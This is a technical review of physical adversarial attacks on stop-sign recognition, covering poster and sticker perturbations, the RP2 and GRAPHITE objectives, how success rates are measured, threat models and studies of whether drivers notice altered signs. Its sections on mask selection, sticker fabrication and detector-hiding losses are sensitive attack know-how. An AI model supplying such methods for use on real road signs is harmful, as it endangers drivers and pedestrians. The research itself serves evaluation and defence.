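# Sticker and poster attacks on stop signs: how limiting the perturbation to the sign's surface changes attack success

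## The attacks and the terms needed to compare them

An adversarial attack on a traffic sign is a deliberate change to the sign, or to an image of it, that makes a computer vision model misread the sign or miss it. Cars with driver assistance or self-driving functions run such models on camera images. Researchers often target stop signs because a car that misses one may drive into crossing traffic. Early attacks were digital and could alter any pixel of an image, including the sky and trees behind the sign. Later attacks alter only the sign, with a printed poster or a few stickers. A person could carry out such an attack on a street, but it gives the attacker a smaller area to alter. The sections below examine how much this restriction reduces the success rate, starting with argument and theory, then covering photographs, video and simulation, and ending with tests on driving systems and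 commercial cars.

### Three attacks on one sign

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) shows two pictures of a stop sign that look the same to a person. One is an ordinary photograph. The other has a faint computed pattern added to it, and a neural network labelled it a yield sign. The pattern exists only in the image file, not on the sign itself. A whole-image perturbation is a change that may alter any pixel of the image, including the background.

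Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked physical stop signs. For the poster attack, they printed a complete altered stop sign. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), who tried the same signs on other models in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, describe the poster as looking "like a faded stop sign". For the sticker attack, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers, shaped to pass for graffiti or abstract art, on parts of a real sign's face. Both attacks were meant to make the model classify the sign as "Speed Limit 45".

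The poster and sticker attacks are both object-constrained perturbations, meaning changes confined to the surface of the target object. The RP2 (Robust Physical Perturbations) algorithm produces both by optimising one pattern over many views of the sign. The two attacks differ mainly in the mask, a grid of ones and zeros that marks which pixels the attack may change. For a poster, the ones can cover the whole face of the sign, while for stickers they cover only a patch or two. A whole-image attack is equivalent to using a mask with ones across the whole image.

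In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues describe making stickers by printing the whole altered sign at the size of a U.S. stop sign and cutting out two rectangular bars. They used the rest of the print as a stencil to place the bars on a real sign.

### How large a change is

The adversarial perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original. For a grey image it is a list of numbers, δ, one for each pixel, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. Researchers usually measure its size with a p-norm, for which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula:

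‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of all the changes. With p = 2 it is the L2 norm, or Euclidean distance. L2 squares each change before adding, so a few large changes weigh more than many small ones with the same sum. L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) points out that an attack with an L-infinity limit may alter every pixel, as long as none changes by more than the limit. L0 is the number of changed pixels, regardless of how much each one changes.

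An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Two attackers alter the same grey image of 32 by 32 pixels (1,024 in all). One shifts every pixel by 0.02. The other adds stickers that cover 100 pixels and shift each of them by 0.8.

| | L-infinity | L1 | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint change to the whole image | 0.02 | 20.5 | 0.64 | 1,024 |
| Stickers on part of the sign | 0.8 | 80 | 8 | 100 |

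The sticker attack is about a tenth the size of the other attack by L0 but forty times larger by L-infinity, so calling a perturbation "small" tells the reader little unless the measure is named. Carlini and Wagner report an extreme case of a perturbation that is small by L-infinity. They made Inception v3, a standard image classifier, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change invisible to the eye.

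None of these norms perfectly measures what people notice, as Carlini and Wagner concede. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes imperceptible changes, which a person cannot see, from inconspicuous ones, which a person may see without becoming suspicious. Stickers that resemble graffiti are inconspicuous in this sense.

A digital attack normally works within a budget, ε. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) defines the permitted images as those whose distance from the original, in the chosen norm, is at most ε. A sticker designer may use very strong colours on a small area, which would exceed a tight L-infinity budget. So if a whole-image attack and a sticker attack score differently, the cause may be the area each could change, how strongly each could change it, or both. Isolating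 the effect of area requires a comparison that holds strength fixed.

### The model, the goal and the attacker's knowledge

A classifier takes an image and returns one label. Eykholt and colleagues used classifiers in their 2017 experiments. They photographed the sign, cropped the picture to it by hand, resized the crop and passed it to the model. A detector takes the full scene and must find the sign before labelling it. Lu and colleagues describe a detector's output as a set of boxes selected as worth labelling, each with a label.

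YOLO v2, the detector in Eykholt and colleagues' 2018 paper, divides the scene into a 19 by 19 grid and predicts five boxes for each cell, 1,805 in total. For each box, it outputs a confidence that the box holds an object and a probability for each of 80 kinds of object. To hide a stop sign, the attacker has to push the stop-sign probability below the detection threshold in every box. The sign also moves across the grid and grows as the car approaches. An attack on a classifier has to work on only one crop, in which the sign is always near the centre and about the same size.

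A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label, such as "Speed Limit 45", while an untargeted attack only needs to prevent the correct label. Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so the untargeted success rate on the same pictures is always at least as high as the targeted rate. Attacks on detectors can also aim to make the detector miss a real sign (a hiding attack) or report a sign that is not there (an appearing attack). Eykholt and colleagues call these "disappearance" and "creation" attacks.

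Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attacker has its full architecture and parameters, and can compute which pixel changes push its output towards a wrong answer. Eykholt and colleagues chose this setting for their 2017 tests, reasoning that an attacker might reverse-engineer a close copy of a car's model and that a defence has to hold against a strong attacker. A black-box attacker doesn't have access to the model's architecture or parameters.

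One black-box method is the transfer attack, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and uses it on another. It works to the extent that different models make the same mistakes. Papernot and colleagues sent images to a remote model and trained a substitute model on the images and the returned labels. They then computed altered images on the substitute and submitted them to the remote model. An attacker who cannot query a car's vision system has to start from a public model and hope that it is similar enough. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, treat this as the realistic case for commercial cars, since manufacturers keep their systems closed. For the same printed sign, the white-box success rate, measured on the model used to compute the perturbation, is usually higher than the transfer rate,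 measured on a different model.

### The success formula

Attack success rate sounds like a simple count of the times a model got the sign wrong. The difficulty is that models also misread ordinary signs. Eykholt and colleagues' 2017 paper deals with this by pairing each picture of the altered sign with a picture of a clean sign from the same distance and angle:

success rate = (positions where the model reads the clean sign correctly and gives the altered sign the target label) ÷ (positions where the model reads the clean sign correctly)

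For an untargeted attack, "gives the altered sign the target label" becomes "gives the altered sign any label except the right one".

Suppose that a researcher photographs a clean and an altered stop sign from ten positions, with "Speed Limit 45" as the target. These results are invented:

| Position | Label for the clean sign | Label for the altered sign | In the count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Stop | Speed Limit 45 | Yes |
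| 7 | Stop | Yield | Yes |
| 8 and 9 | Stop | Stop | Yes |
| 10 | Yield | Speed Limit 45 | No |

Position 10 is excluded from both the numerator and the denominator. The model also misread the clean sign from there, so its error on the altered sign is not evidence that the alteration had an effect. The targeted success rate is 6 out of 9, or 66.7%, and the untargeted rate is 7 out of 9, or 77.8%. Counting all ten positions would give 70% and 80%.

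The correction is small here, and it is zero for one of Eykholt and colleagues' two classifiers, which read every clean sign correctly. It can be very large for detectors at long distances. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed an unaltered stop sign at the roadside and ran YOLO v2 on the video. The detector found the sign in every frame up to 10 metres, in 71.3% of frames between 10 and 15 metres, in 31.3% between 15 and 20 metres, and in none beyond that. Counting every missed sign as a success, without the clean-sign condition, would therefore give an attack a 100% success rate at 25 metres even if it had no effect.

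### Photographs, frames, test images and drives

Studies that use the same formula can still apply it to different kinds of images. Eykholt and colleagues' stationary tests used photographs from 15 combinations of distance and angle. Eight of the 15 were taken from 10 feet away or less, and the farthest from 40 feet. For their drive-by tests, they filmed from a moving car, starting about 250 feet from the sign, and kept every tenth frame. At a steady speed, a car would spend 4% of that approach within 10 feet of the sign and 84% of it more than 40 feet away, beyond the range of the photographs. The real car's speed varied from 0 to 20 miles an hour, so the true shares will differ. The success rate for photographs therefore mostly reflects close range, while the rate for video frames gives more weight to the distances where the car spends more time. The two rates could differ widely for the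 same stickers on the same sign.

Test distances can't be compared directly when the printed sign is not full size. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which tests an attack confined to the edges of traffic signs, reports success on photographs of signs printed on A4 paper. A sheet of A4 is 21 centimetres wide and a U.S. stop sign is about 76, so a stop sign printed across the full width of the sheet looks as large at 2 metres as a real one does at about 7.

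A success rate means different things in digital and physical tests. In a digital test such as Papernot and colleagues', the attacker computes a new perturbation for each image, so a rate of 80% means that four images in five can be attacked successfully. A physical test uses many pictures of one printed pattern, and 80% means that this pattern works from four viewpoints in five. The physical attack is harder because the attacker must choose the pattern before knowing where the camera will be.

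Unlike these measures, the violation rate in Wang and colleagues' 2023 paper is based on whole drives. It is the number of drives in which the car goes past the stop line, divided by all drives. A car that detects the sign in time to brake may stop correctly even if its detector fails in most other frames.

Whether an attack that succeeds in some frames also succeeds over a whole drive depends on the car's software. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to label some of the frames and take a majority vote, so an attack that succeeded in 60% of those frames would succeed for the drive. Wang and colleagues found a different design in commercial cars, which keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. Their 2024 paper gives an example in which an attack fails in every frame of the first stretch of the approach and succeeds in every frame of the second, so its success rate over all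 frames is 50%. For a hiding attack, the success rate for the drive is 0%, because the car already stored the sign in the first stretch. For an appearing attack, it is 100%, because the car stores the false sign in the second stretch.

The gap widens as the approach gets longer. Suppose an attack has an 80% chance of success in each of five stretches, independently of the others. A hiding attack must succeed in all five, which has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. An appearing attack needs to succeed only once, which has a probability of 1 − 0.2⁵, or more than 99.9%.

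Researchers now often report both kinds of number. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) tests patterns carried by pedestrians. It reports detections frame by frame, and separately counts an attack as successful only if the car stops completely for a false stop sign. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) also reports the share of trials in which the vehicle stops.

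Drives are expensive, however, and the samples are small. Wang and colleagues repeated each set-up three times in their 2024 tests on commercial cars, so the rate for a single set-up could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. With 15 photographs, each one changes the rate by 6.7 percentage points.

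## Why an attacker on the road is limited to the sign's surface

A success rate on altered signs matters for road safety only if someone could alter a sign that way on an actual road. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017) sets out a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. This paper is an earlier version of Eykholt and colleagues' paper on classifiers.

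### The argument from access

Evtimov and colleagues point out that an attacker who has broken into the car's computer and can edit the camera's images doesn't need a subtle perturbation. The attacker could feed the classifier a picture of a different sign, or bypass it and tamper with other control software. A whole-image attack on a car therefore assumes access that makes the attack unnecessary. The assumption is more reasonable for an online service like the one Papernot and colleagues attacked, where anyone who uploads an image controls all of its pixels.

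The attacker who needs a perturbation is at the roadside, with no access to the car. This person can change the sign but has little control over what the camera sees behind it, which also changes as the car moves. In a hypothetical case, a sign stands 3 metres to the side of the camera's path, with a wall 10 metres behind it. As the car drives from 40 metres to 10 metres from the sign, the point on the wall that appears right beside the sign shifts by 2.25 metres, about three sign widths. A pattern painted on the wall would not stay lined up with the sign.

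Evtimov and colleagues note that earlier physical tests by Kurakin and colleagues and by Athalye and Sutskever used printouts of whole pictures, including the background. Those tests showed that a perturbation can still work after being printed and photographed, but not whether it works when the background changes, because the background was part of the print.

The sign's edge is not a strict physical limit, though, because a board bolted to the same post would stay beside the sign from most angles. *Human-Producible Adversarial Examples* (2023), which presents a method for computing patterns that people can make by hand, describes an experiment with black tape placed around a cup but not on it. The attacker can't control the distant scenery, and confining the perturbation to the sign is a simple way to rule out changes to that scenery.

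The printer and the camera also limit the attacker. In a digital attack, the model receives the exact pixel values the attacker chose, but on a road, a change has to survive printing, daylight, the windshield and the camera's sensor. The faint change of 0.02 in the earlier example is about 5 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image, so small errors along the way can erase it. Lu and colleagues had previously printed road signs with imperceptible changes on A4 paper and concluded that adversarial examples do not work in the physical world. Attacks with visible changes later showed that this conclusion was too broad. Printers also reproduce only some colours, so RP2 can include a penalty for colours outside their range.

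Keeping the perturbation on the sign leaves the attacker fewer pixels to change, but the camera makes it necessary to change each one more strongly.

### Making and placing a poster or stickers

For the poster attack, Evtimov and colleagues took 34 photographs of a stop sign from various distances and angles, in different light, and ran RP2 on them. They printed the altered sign at 30 by 30 inches, cut it into an octagon and laid it over a real sign. They chose poster paper because it was cheap. Putting the same faint pattern into the sign itself would require manufacturing a miscoloured sign or damaging an existing one.

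Stickers cover less of the sign, and the team considered them the easiest to make because an ordinary printer is enough. They still used a poster printer, because their stencil had to be full size. They also had to adjust the stickers by hand. White areas on ordinary paper did not photograph as fully white, so they switched to photo paper, which reflects more light. When they shrank images taken from far away or at steep angles, the stickers' colours mixed with neighbouring pixels, so they made the stickers larger than in RP2's output. A real attacker would probably need similar trial and error, with a spare sign to practise on.

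The experiments don't show how long an attacker would spend at the sign. For the drive-by tests, the team used their own signs in a mostly empty parking lot, and a team member held each sign in place. Nobody had to fasten a poster to a mounted sign or line up stickers while traffic passed. The tests also did not cover how long posters or stickers would last in rain.

A passer-by could miss the faded-looking poster, although Evtimov and colleagues concede that a careful observer might see that it covers the real sign. The stickers, one set of which spelled out "LOVE HATE", are plainly visible, so the attacker relies on people taking them for vandalism.

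*Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) suggests that the design can be simpler still. It reports that one or two plain black or white stickers, placed at the same coordinates on every sign tested, caused misclassification. An attacker could then reuse one layout instead of computing a pattern for each sign. The tests used Street View images, so they did not require putting stickers on a real sign. They covered only one small classifier, LISA-CNN, which Evtimov and colleagues had also attacked.

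### Why not knock the sign down?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) accept that the attacker is at the roadside and ask why they would use machine learning. Adversarial stickers take effort and expertise, and may not work on a deployed system. The attacker needs no expertise to put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. A detector also misses a fallen sign from every distance and in any light.

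They also argue that designers have to build cars that can handle a missed stop sign safely, whether or not anyone attacks the sign. Signs blow over in the wind, some junctions lack a sign they should have, pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them, and detectors miss some ordinary signs. If a car can handle a missed stop sign safely, a sticker that hides one adds little danger.

Stickers can make a car read a stop sign as a chosen wrong label, such as "Speed Limit 45", whereas a missing sign gives the car no instruction. Covering the stop sign with a picture of a speed limit sign, an option Gilmer and colleagues include, also gives the car a false instruction, but human drivers would see the fake speed limit too. Stickers therefore have an advantage only if the attacker wants cars to misread a sign that people still read correctly. Being able to choose the label doesn't help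 in a hiding attack, where the car misses the sign just as it would if a bag covered it.

Stickers may also go undiscovered for longer than a fallen sign, a benefit that Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge for less noticeable attacks in general. A fallen stop sign affects every driver at the junction, so someone will probably report it, while people have less reason to report a legible sign with marks on it. However, *The Outline of Deception* argues that physical attacks have to be in place before the target arrives, and that a patch over a sign's numbers or symbols is hard to keep unnoticed for long. Neither paper measured how long an altered sign stays up, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

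Deniability is the weakest reply. Someone caught putting up stickers could claim to be an ordinary vandal, which is harder for someone caught installing a fake speed limit sign. But altering a road sign may be illegal whatever the motive, and a fallen sign is at least as easy to explain, because wind and cars also knock signs over.

A map that lists a stop sign would help the car whether an attacker put stickers on the sign or covered it with a bag. Evtimov and colleagues argued that such maps go out of date, and that roadworks and accidents require temporary signs. This is a fair reason to study sign recognition, but it does not make stickers better than a bag. The argument about missing signs is weaker for appearing attacks, because a car with an outdated map cannot tell whether an unexpected stop sign is fake or new.

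The objection holds for an attacker who only wants a car to run one stop sign. It is weaker for an attacker who wants automated cars to fail, perhaps for weeks, while human drivers carry on as normal. That attacker can make a visible change, but it has to be what Gilmer and colleagues call "content-preserving", so that people still see a stop sign, and "non-suspicious". Whether stickers meet the second condition depends on what people notice.

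### Do people notice altered signs?

Evtimov and colleagues assumed that casual observers would mistake their signs for ordinary vandalism, since defaced signs are common in cities. They called for user studies to check this. *Human-Producible Adversarial Examples* likewise asserts that drivers will not look twice at a stop sign with a few graffiti marks. Yan and Yin, however, state in their review that human observers easily identify patch attacks.

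The most direct test is a virtual-reality study by Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Avara*. They report 89 participants in the full study, but 60 in the paper's introduction. All held U.S. driver's licences and wore eye-tracking headsets. A simulated self-driving car took them through three junctions at 30 miles an hour, past a clean stop sign, then a dirty one, then an adversarial one. The adversarial signs came from five methods, including RP2. Participants could take control at any time, and afterwards rated each sign from 1 (normal) to 5 (very abnormal).

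The adversarial signs received an average rating of 3.60, against 2.28 for the dirty signs, and participants looked at them for longer. This is evidence against the assumption that people see adversarial marks as ordinary wear. Even so, only 42% of participants took control at the adversarial sign on the first drive, compared with 64% after a short lesson on adversarial attacks.

The study's design makes these figures hard to interpret. The adversarial sign always came last and was the only one the car was programmed to drive past. A participant who saw the car fail to brake had a reason to take over, and perhaps to remember the sign as odd, regardless of how the sign looked. The results for individual attacks fit this explanation. Ma and colleagues report that 70% took control for FGSM, a digital attack that makes small changes, and 52% for SLAP, which was much more conspicuous and drew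 longer looks. These rates are also hard to reconcile with an overall figure of 42%, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

The simulation probably also made the alterations easier to see. People in a pilot study had trouble seeing the sign's surface, so the researchers brightened the scene and reduced the car's speed from 45 to 30 miles an hour. Some pilot participants braked when they saw a red sign in the distance and paid it little attention after that. RP2 was among the attacks that drew less attention than SLAP. The study shows that people can notice altered signs under favourable conditions, but not how often they would notice RP2 stickers on a real street.

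A driver who notices the stickers also has to realise that the car might misread the sign. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) argues that drivers of semi-autonomous cars such as Teslas can spot stickers and take over. *Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs* (Garcia, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a driver could see the marks and still trust the car. In that study, 230 online participants viewed 88 images of road signs that were clean, faintly altered, visibly altered or scrambled, and rated how well they and "current AI technology" could identify each sign. They rated the AI below themselves but overestimated its ability to read the attacked signs. The study measured expectations using still images and involved no driving.

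*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* includes another user study, on appearing attacks. The paper's method, DiffSign, uses an image generator to make pictures that a detector identifies as a traffic sign. The researchers asked 121 people whether each image showed a real sign of the relevant type and whether it was likely to appear in daily life.

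| Image | Saw a real sign | Likely in daily life |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sign | 90% | not reported |
| NDD (generated image), with the word "STOP" | 68% | 63% |
| NDD, without the word | 26% | 18% |
| SIB (pixel pattern) | 21% | 12% |
| FTE (pixel pattern) | not reported | 14% |
| DiffSign | 21% | 41% |

DiffSign images looked more plausible than the pixel patterns, but most people did not expect to see one in daily life. The 41% figure is hard to judge because there is no figure for an ordinary sign on the second question. The images were also stand-alone fakes, so the percentages don't apply to a real stop sign with stickers on it.

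In a further test, the researchers showed 100 people generated images of stop signs with one feature removed. When the word "STOP" was missing, people recognised the image as a stop sign 19% of the time, while the models detected it 82% of the time. This suggests that if stickers leave the word readable, most drivers will still be able to obey the sign, even if they notice the stickers.

*The Outline of Deception* measures the stealth of its edge patches with image-similarity scores. On SSIM, which compares the structure of two images and gives 1 for identical ones, the edge patch averaged 0.929. An ordinary square patch scored higher, at 0.959, perhaps because it covered only 3.5% of the image. Evidently, a small patch can be obvious without lowering the score much. The method also allows a colour difference of 12, although the paper describes anything from 10 to 49 on that scale as clearly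 noticeable. Ma and colleagues found only weak to moderate correlations, between −0.11 and 0.36, between four such measures and how long drivers looked at a sign, so similarity scores are a poor substitute for asking people.

Making an attack less noticeable also appears to lower its success rate. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) describes a test in which researchers pinned printed signs to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. Across six models, visible attacks generally succeeded more often than inconspicuous ones. An attacker who needs a sign to stay up for weeks may have to accept a lower success rate than they would get with the most conspicuous design.

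### What the attacker is assumed to know

The least realistic assumption left in the 2017 threat model is white-box access, since the attacker cannot touch the car's computer but somehow knows the classifier running on it. Evtimov and colleagues list black-box physical attacks as an open question. A white-box success rate is therefore a better measure of how vulnerable a model is than of what a vandal could do. UC Irvine (2025) has since publicised sticker attacks on commercial cars as cheap and easy to carry out.

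Other simplifications help the attacker. The 2017 tests kept the sign unobstructed and did not vary the lighting systematically. They also excluded the rest of the car's control system, including any map or other software that might catch the error.

### Stickers on the camera lens

An attacker could also leave the sign alone and alter the camera. In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) put a mostly transparent sticker printed with small dots over a camera lens. The dots appear as faint blurs in the same places in every image, so this physical attack can perturb the whole image. It affects every object of the chosen class in the camera's view.

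A dot on the lens is too far out of focus to produce fine detail, so the attacker can choose only the position and colour of each blur. Li and colleagues allowed up to ten dots in ten possible colours, with size and opacity fixed in advance. In tests with a printed sticker, a general image classifier gave about half of the video frames the attacker's chosen wrong label, averaged over five pairs of objects and target labels. Digitally simulated dots reduced accuracy on street signs from 64% to 18%.

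These were also white-box results. The attacker has to reach the camera of every target car, whereas one altered stop sign is visible to every car that passes. Gilmer and colleagues' objection also applies, since anyone who can put a sticker on the lens could cover the lens instead.

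## Theory: how the limit enters the optimisation and what it should cost

RP2 finds its pattern by minimising one formula, in which a single factor, the mask, limits the pattern to the sign's surface. The formula shows how a poster attack differs from a sticker attack. A linear approximation of it gives a rough estimate of how much stronger a change has to be when it covers less of the image.

### The RP2 objective, term by term

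Take a single digital picture x and a target label y*, such as "Speed Limit 45". The attacker wants a perturbation δ that makes the classifier f give the altered picture, x + δ, the label y*. A loss function J measures how far the classifier is from doing so. Attacks on classifiers typically use cross-entropy, which here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the target. A probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6, and a probability of 80% gives a loss of 0.22. The attack searches for the δ that minimises

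J(f(x + δ), y*)

This expression doesn't limit the size of the change. The usual remedy is to add a penalty, which is the p-norm of δ multiplied by a weight λ:

λ‖δ‖ₚ + J(f(x + δ), y*)

A higher λ produces a fainter pattern. Evtimov and colleagues raised λ for an attack on a Right Turn sign because they wanted a subtle change confined to the arrow.

Because one pattern has to work from many viewpoints, RP2 minimises the average loss over a set of views, xᵢ. The set includes photographs taken at different distances and angles, and digital edits that vary other conditions, such as lighting. Eykholt and colleagues suggest in their 2018 paper on detectors that purely synthetic views can miss subtleties of the physical environment. Cross-entropy grows without limit as the target's probability approaches zero, so minimising the average favours a pattern that works reasonably well in every view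 over one that works very well in most but fails in a few.

RP2 confines the perturbation δ to the sign by multiplying it, pixel by pixel, by the mask M. This keeps δ where M is 1 and removes it where M is 0. M is 0 over the background, so the optimiser can't lower the loss by changing pixels there.

The attacker computes one pattern for one sign, but the sign's size, rotation and viewing angle vary between photographs. For each photograph i, an alignment function, Tᵢ, transforms the masked pattern to match, so that it appears on the sign as a real print would. If the sign is rotated by 10 degrees, Tᵢ rotates the pattern by 10 degrees too.

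The last term is the non-printability score (NPS), which comes from earlier work on printed glasses frames that fool face recognition. For each colour in the pattern, the score multiplies together that colour's distances from all the colours on a list of printable ones. A colour on the list therefore adds nothing, and a colour far from all of them adds a lot. Eykholt and colleagues also mention that a printer may reproduce colours inaccurately.

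With all the terms in place, RP2 looks for the δ that minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS(M·δ) + average over i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)

To switch from a poster to stickers, the attacker only has to change M and can leave every other term as it is.

Every sticker pattern is also a permitted poster pattern, since the attacker could set the rest of the poster's perturbation to zero, and every poster pattern is a permitted whole-image pattern. With the same views and the same λ, the best poster must therefore do at least as well on the objective as the best sticker design, and the best whole-image perturbation at least as well as the best poster. Measured success rates can still come out in a different order, because the optimiser may not find the best pattern and the formula leaves out glare on the paper and errors in cutting and placement.

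### Where to put the stickers

The mask is an input to the formula, so the attacker has to choose it. Evtimov and colleagues first used the "LOVE HATE" lettering as the mask, but the attack succeeded less often than the poster. They suspected that the letters covered parts of the sign that had little influence on the classifier.

To find the influential parts, they ran RP2 with the poster's octagonal mask but with an L1 penalty. The resulting pattern concentrated in several fairly small regions. They then drew a new mask of rectangles over those regions and ran RP2 again with an L2 penalty, which produced the stickers that resemble abstract art.

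The L1 norm works as a search tool because it concentrates the change on the pixel that affects the loss most. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) derives the best small step under each norm from the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel changes. Suppose three pixels have gradients of 3, 2 and 1. Under an L-infinity limit, the best step changes all three by the full limit. Under an L2 limit, it changes them in the proportion 3 to 2 to 1. Under an L1 limit, it changes only the first pixel, by the full limit.

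RP2 uses penalties instead of fixed limits, but the same reasoning applies. With an L1 penalty, each extra unit of change to a pixel adds the same amount to the penalty, however much the pixel has already changed, so pixels with weak influence stay unchanged. With an L2 penalty, the first small change to a pixel adds almost nothing, so nearly every pixel ends up changing a little. Evtimov and colleagues describe the L1 penalty as a penalty on the number of modified pixels. Strictly, that number is the L0 norm, but the L1 penalty has a similar effect and is much easier to optimise.

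The output of the first run would make a poor sticker because its regions have irregular outlines and the penalty still limits the size of the changes inside them. Redrawing the regions as rectangles gives shapes that a person can cut out, and the second run can then optimise their colours. Rectangles were chosen partly for their appearance, and they are not guaranteed to be the best patches of their size.

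Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues (2020), in *GRAPHITE*, criticise this procedure for relying on manual experimentation. Their own method chooses the mask and the pattern together, by minimising

λ‖M‖₀ − (share of transformed views that receive the target label)

Here ‖M‖₀ is the number of pixels in the mask, so λ sets the trade-off between mask area and attack success. Feng and colleagues prove that finding the best pattern within a limited mask size is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can solve every case efficiently. Trying every mask is infeasible even for a tiny picture, because a small octagonal sign of 848 pixels has more than 10¹³⁰ possible 102-pixel masks.

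When the model's internals are known, GRAPHITE shrinks the mask greedily. It starts with a mask over the whole sign and computes an attack. It then multiplies the gradient by the perturbation for each small square of pixels, removes the four squares with the lowest values, and recomputes the attack on the remaining area. It repeats this until the attack works in fewer than 80% of 100 random digital transformations.

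Feng and colleagues also built a version that needs only the model's final label. They ran it on all 1,806 pairs of true and target labels among 43 types of German road sign. The average mask covered 16.6% of the picture, and the attacks worked in an average of 77.8% of the transformed views. The search had no access to gradients, so other methods might succeed with smaller masks.

### Changes for detectors

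Hiding a sign from a detector requires a different loss. Cross-entropy compares one list of probabilities with one target label, but a hiding attack has to suppress the stop sign in all 1,805 of YOLO v2's boxes. Eykholt and colleagues therefore define the loss as the highest stop-sign probability in any box:

J_d = max over all boxes of P(stop sign in that box)

The optimiser lowers the highest box probability until another box has the highest, then lowers that one, and continues until every box is below the detection threshold. Minimising the average instead would be a poor substitute, because if one box has a probability of 70% and the other 1,804 have zero, the average is only 0.04% but the detector still finds the sign.

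The hiding version of RP2 is an untargeted attack because it only lowers the score of the correct label, whereas RP2 for classifiers raises the score of a chosen wrong label.

Another problem in Eykholt and colleagues' first attempts was that a pattern stopped working once the sign was in a different part of the picture. They attribute this to the detector's use of context. A sign in a new place also falls in other grid cells, where different weights in the network produce the prediction. They solved the problem by placing the sign at a random position and rotation in each round of the optimisation. This also made it easier to align the pattern with the sign, because the program generates each view itself and can apply the same transformation to both, instead of working out how the sign is positioned in a photograph.

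The third change replaces the p-norm in the penalty with total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(M·δ) = Σ |difference from the pixel below| + |difference from the pixel to the right|

Eykholt and colleagues made this change because the p-norm gave very pixelated patterns, which lost their effect as the camera moved away. An invented example shows why the p-norm doesn't prevent this. Two stickers of 10 by 10 pixels each change every pixel by 0.8. The first is a solid block that brightens every pixel, and the second is a chessboard of brighter and darker pixels. Both have an L2 norm of 8, but the total variation is 32 for the solid block and 320 for the chessboard. From twice as far away, each two-by-two group of pixels blurs into one. The chessboard then averages out to no change, while the solid block still changes the sign by 0.8.

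The detector version therefore minimises

λ·TV(M·δ) + NPS(M·δ) + average over i of J_d(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ))

The mask has the same role as before.

Eykholt and colleagues also adapted RP2 to an appearing attack, which puts the mask at a random place in the scene because there is no sign to confine it to. Under its loss, the optimiser first raises the detector's confidence that a box contains some object and then, once this passes 20%, the probability that the object is a stop sign. The attack is limited in area but not in location, so the attacker could put the sticker on a wall or a cupboard.

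### What a smaller area costs in strength

A linear approximation shows how area and strength trade off. For a small perturbation, the change in the loss is roughly the sum of the separate effects of the pixels. If gᵢ is the gradient at pixel i,

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

Consider an untargeted attack, which tries to raise the loss for the correct label. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the best choice is to brighten a pixel by ε where its gradient is positive and darken it by ε where the gradient is negative. Every pixel then contributes ε|gᵢ|, and with a mask the total is

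rise in the loss ≈ ε × Σ |gᵢ|, summed over the pixels inside the mask

The same expression gives how far the target label's loss can fall in a targeted attack. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) prove the general rule for an unmasked image in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They note that the contributions add up because the attacker matches each change to its gradient, whereas the effects of random noise would mostly cancel.

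Suppose, for illustration, that the classifier receives a grey crop of 32 by 32 pixels, that the octagon touches all four edges, and that every pixel has the same gradient. A regular octagon fills 82.8% of its square, so the sign covers 848 of the 1,024 pixels. Suppose also that a poster changes each of those 848 pixels by 16 of the 255 brightness steps. A sticker that covers 102 pixels, about 12% of the sign, must change each of its pixels by 16 × 848 ÷ 102, or about 133 steps, to have the same estimated effect.

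| Area the attack may change | Pixels | Change per pixel for the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole crop | 1,024 | 13/255 |
| Poster | 848 | 16/255 |
| Sticker, gradients equal to the sign's average | 102 | 133/255 |
| Sticker, gradients three times the sign's average | 102 | 44/255 |

Confining the attack to the sign barely increases the required change here, because the crop contains almost nothing else. Going from poster to sticker multiplies the required change by 8.3. Good placement can offset much of that increase. If the sticker covers pixels with three times the average gradient, the required change falls to about 44 steps, but the sticker's 12% of the sign would then have to hold 36% of its total gradient. The L1 run is a search for such regions, although Evtimov and colleagues don't report how concentrated the gradients were.

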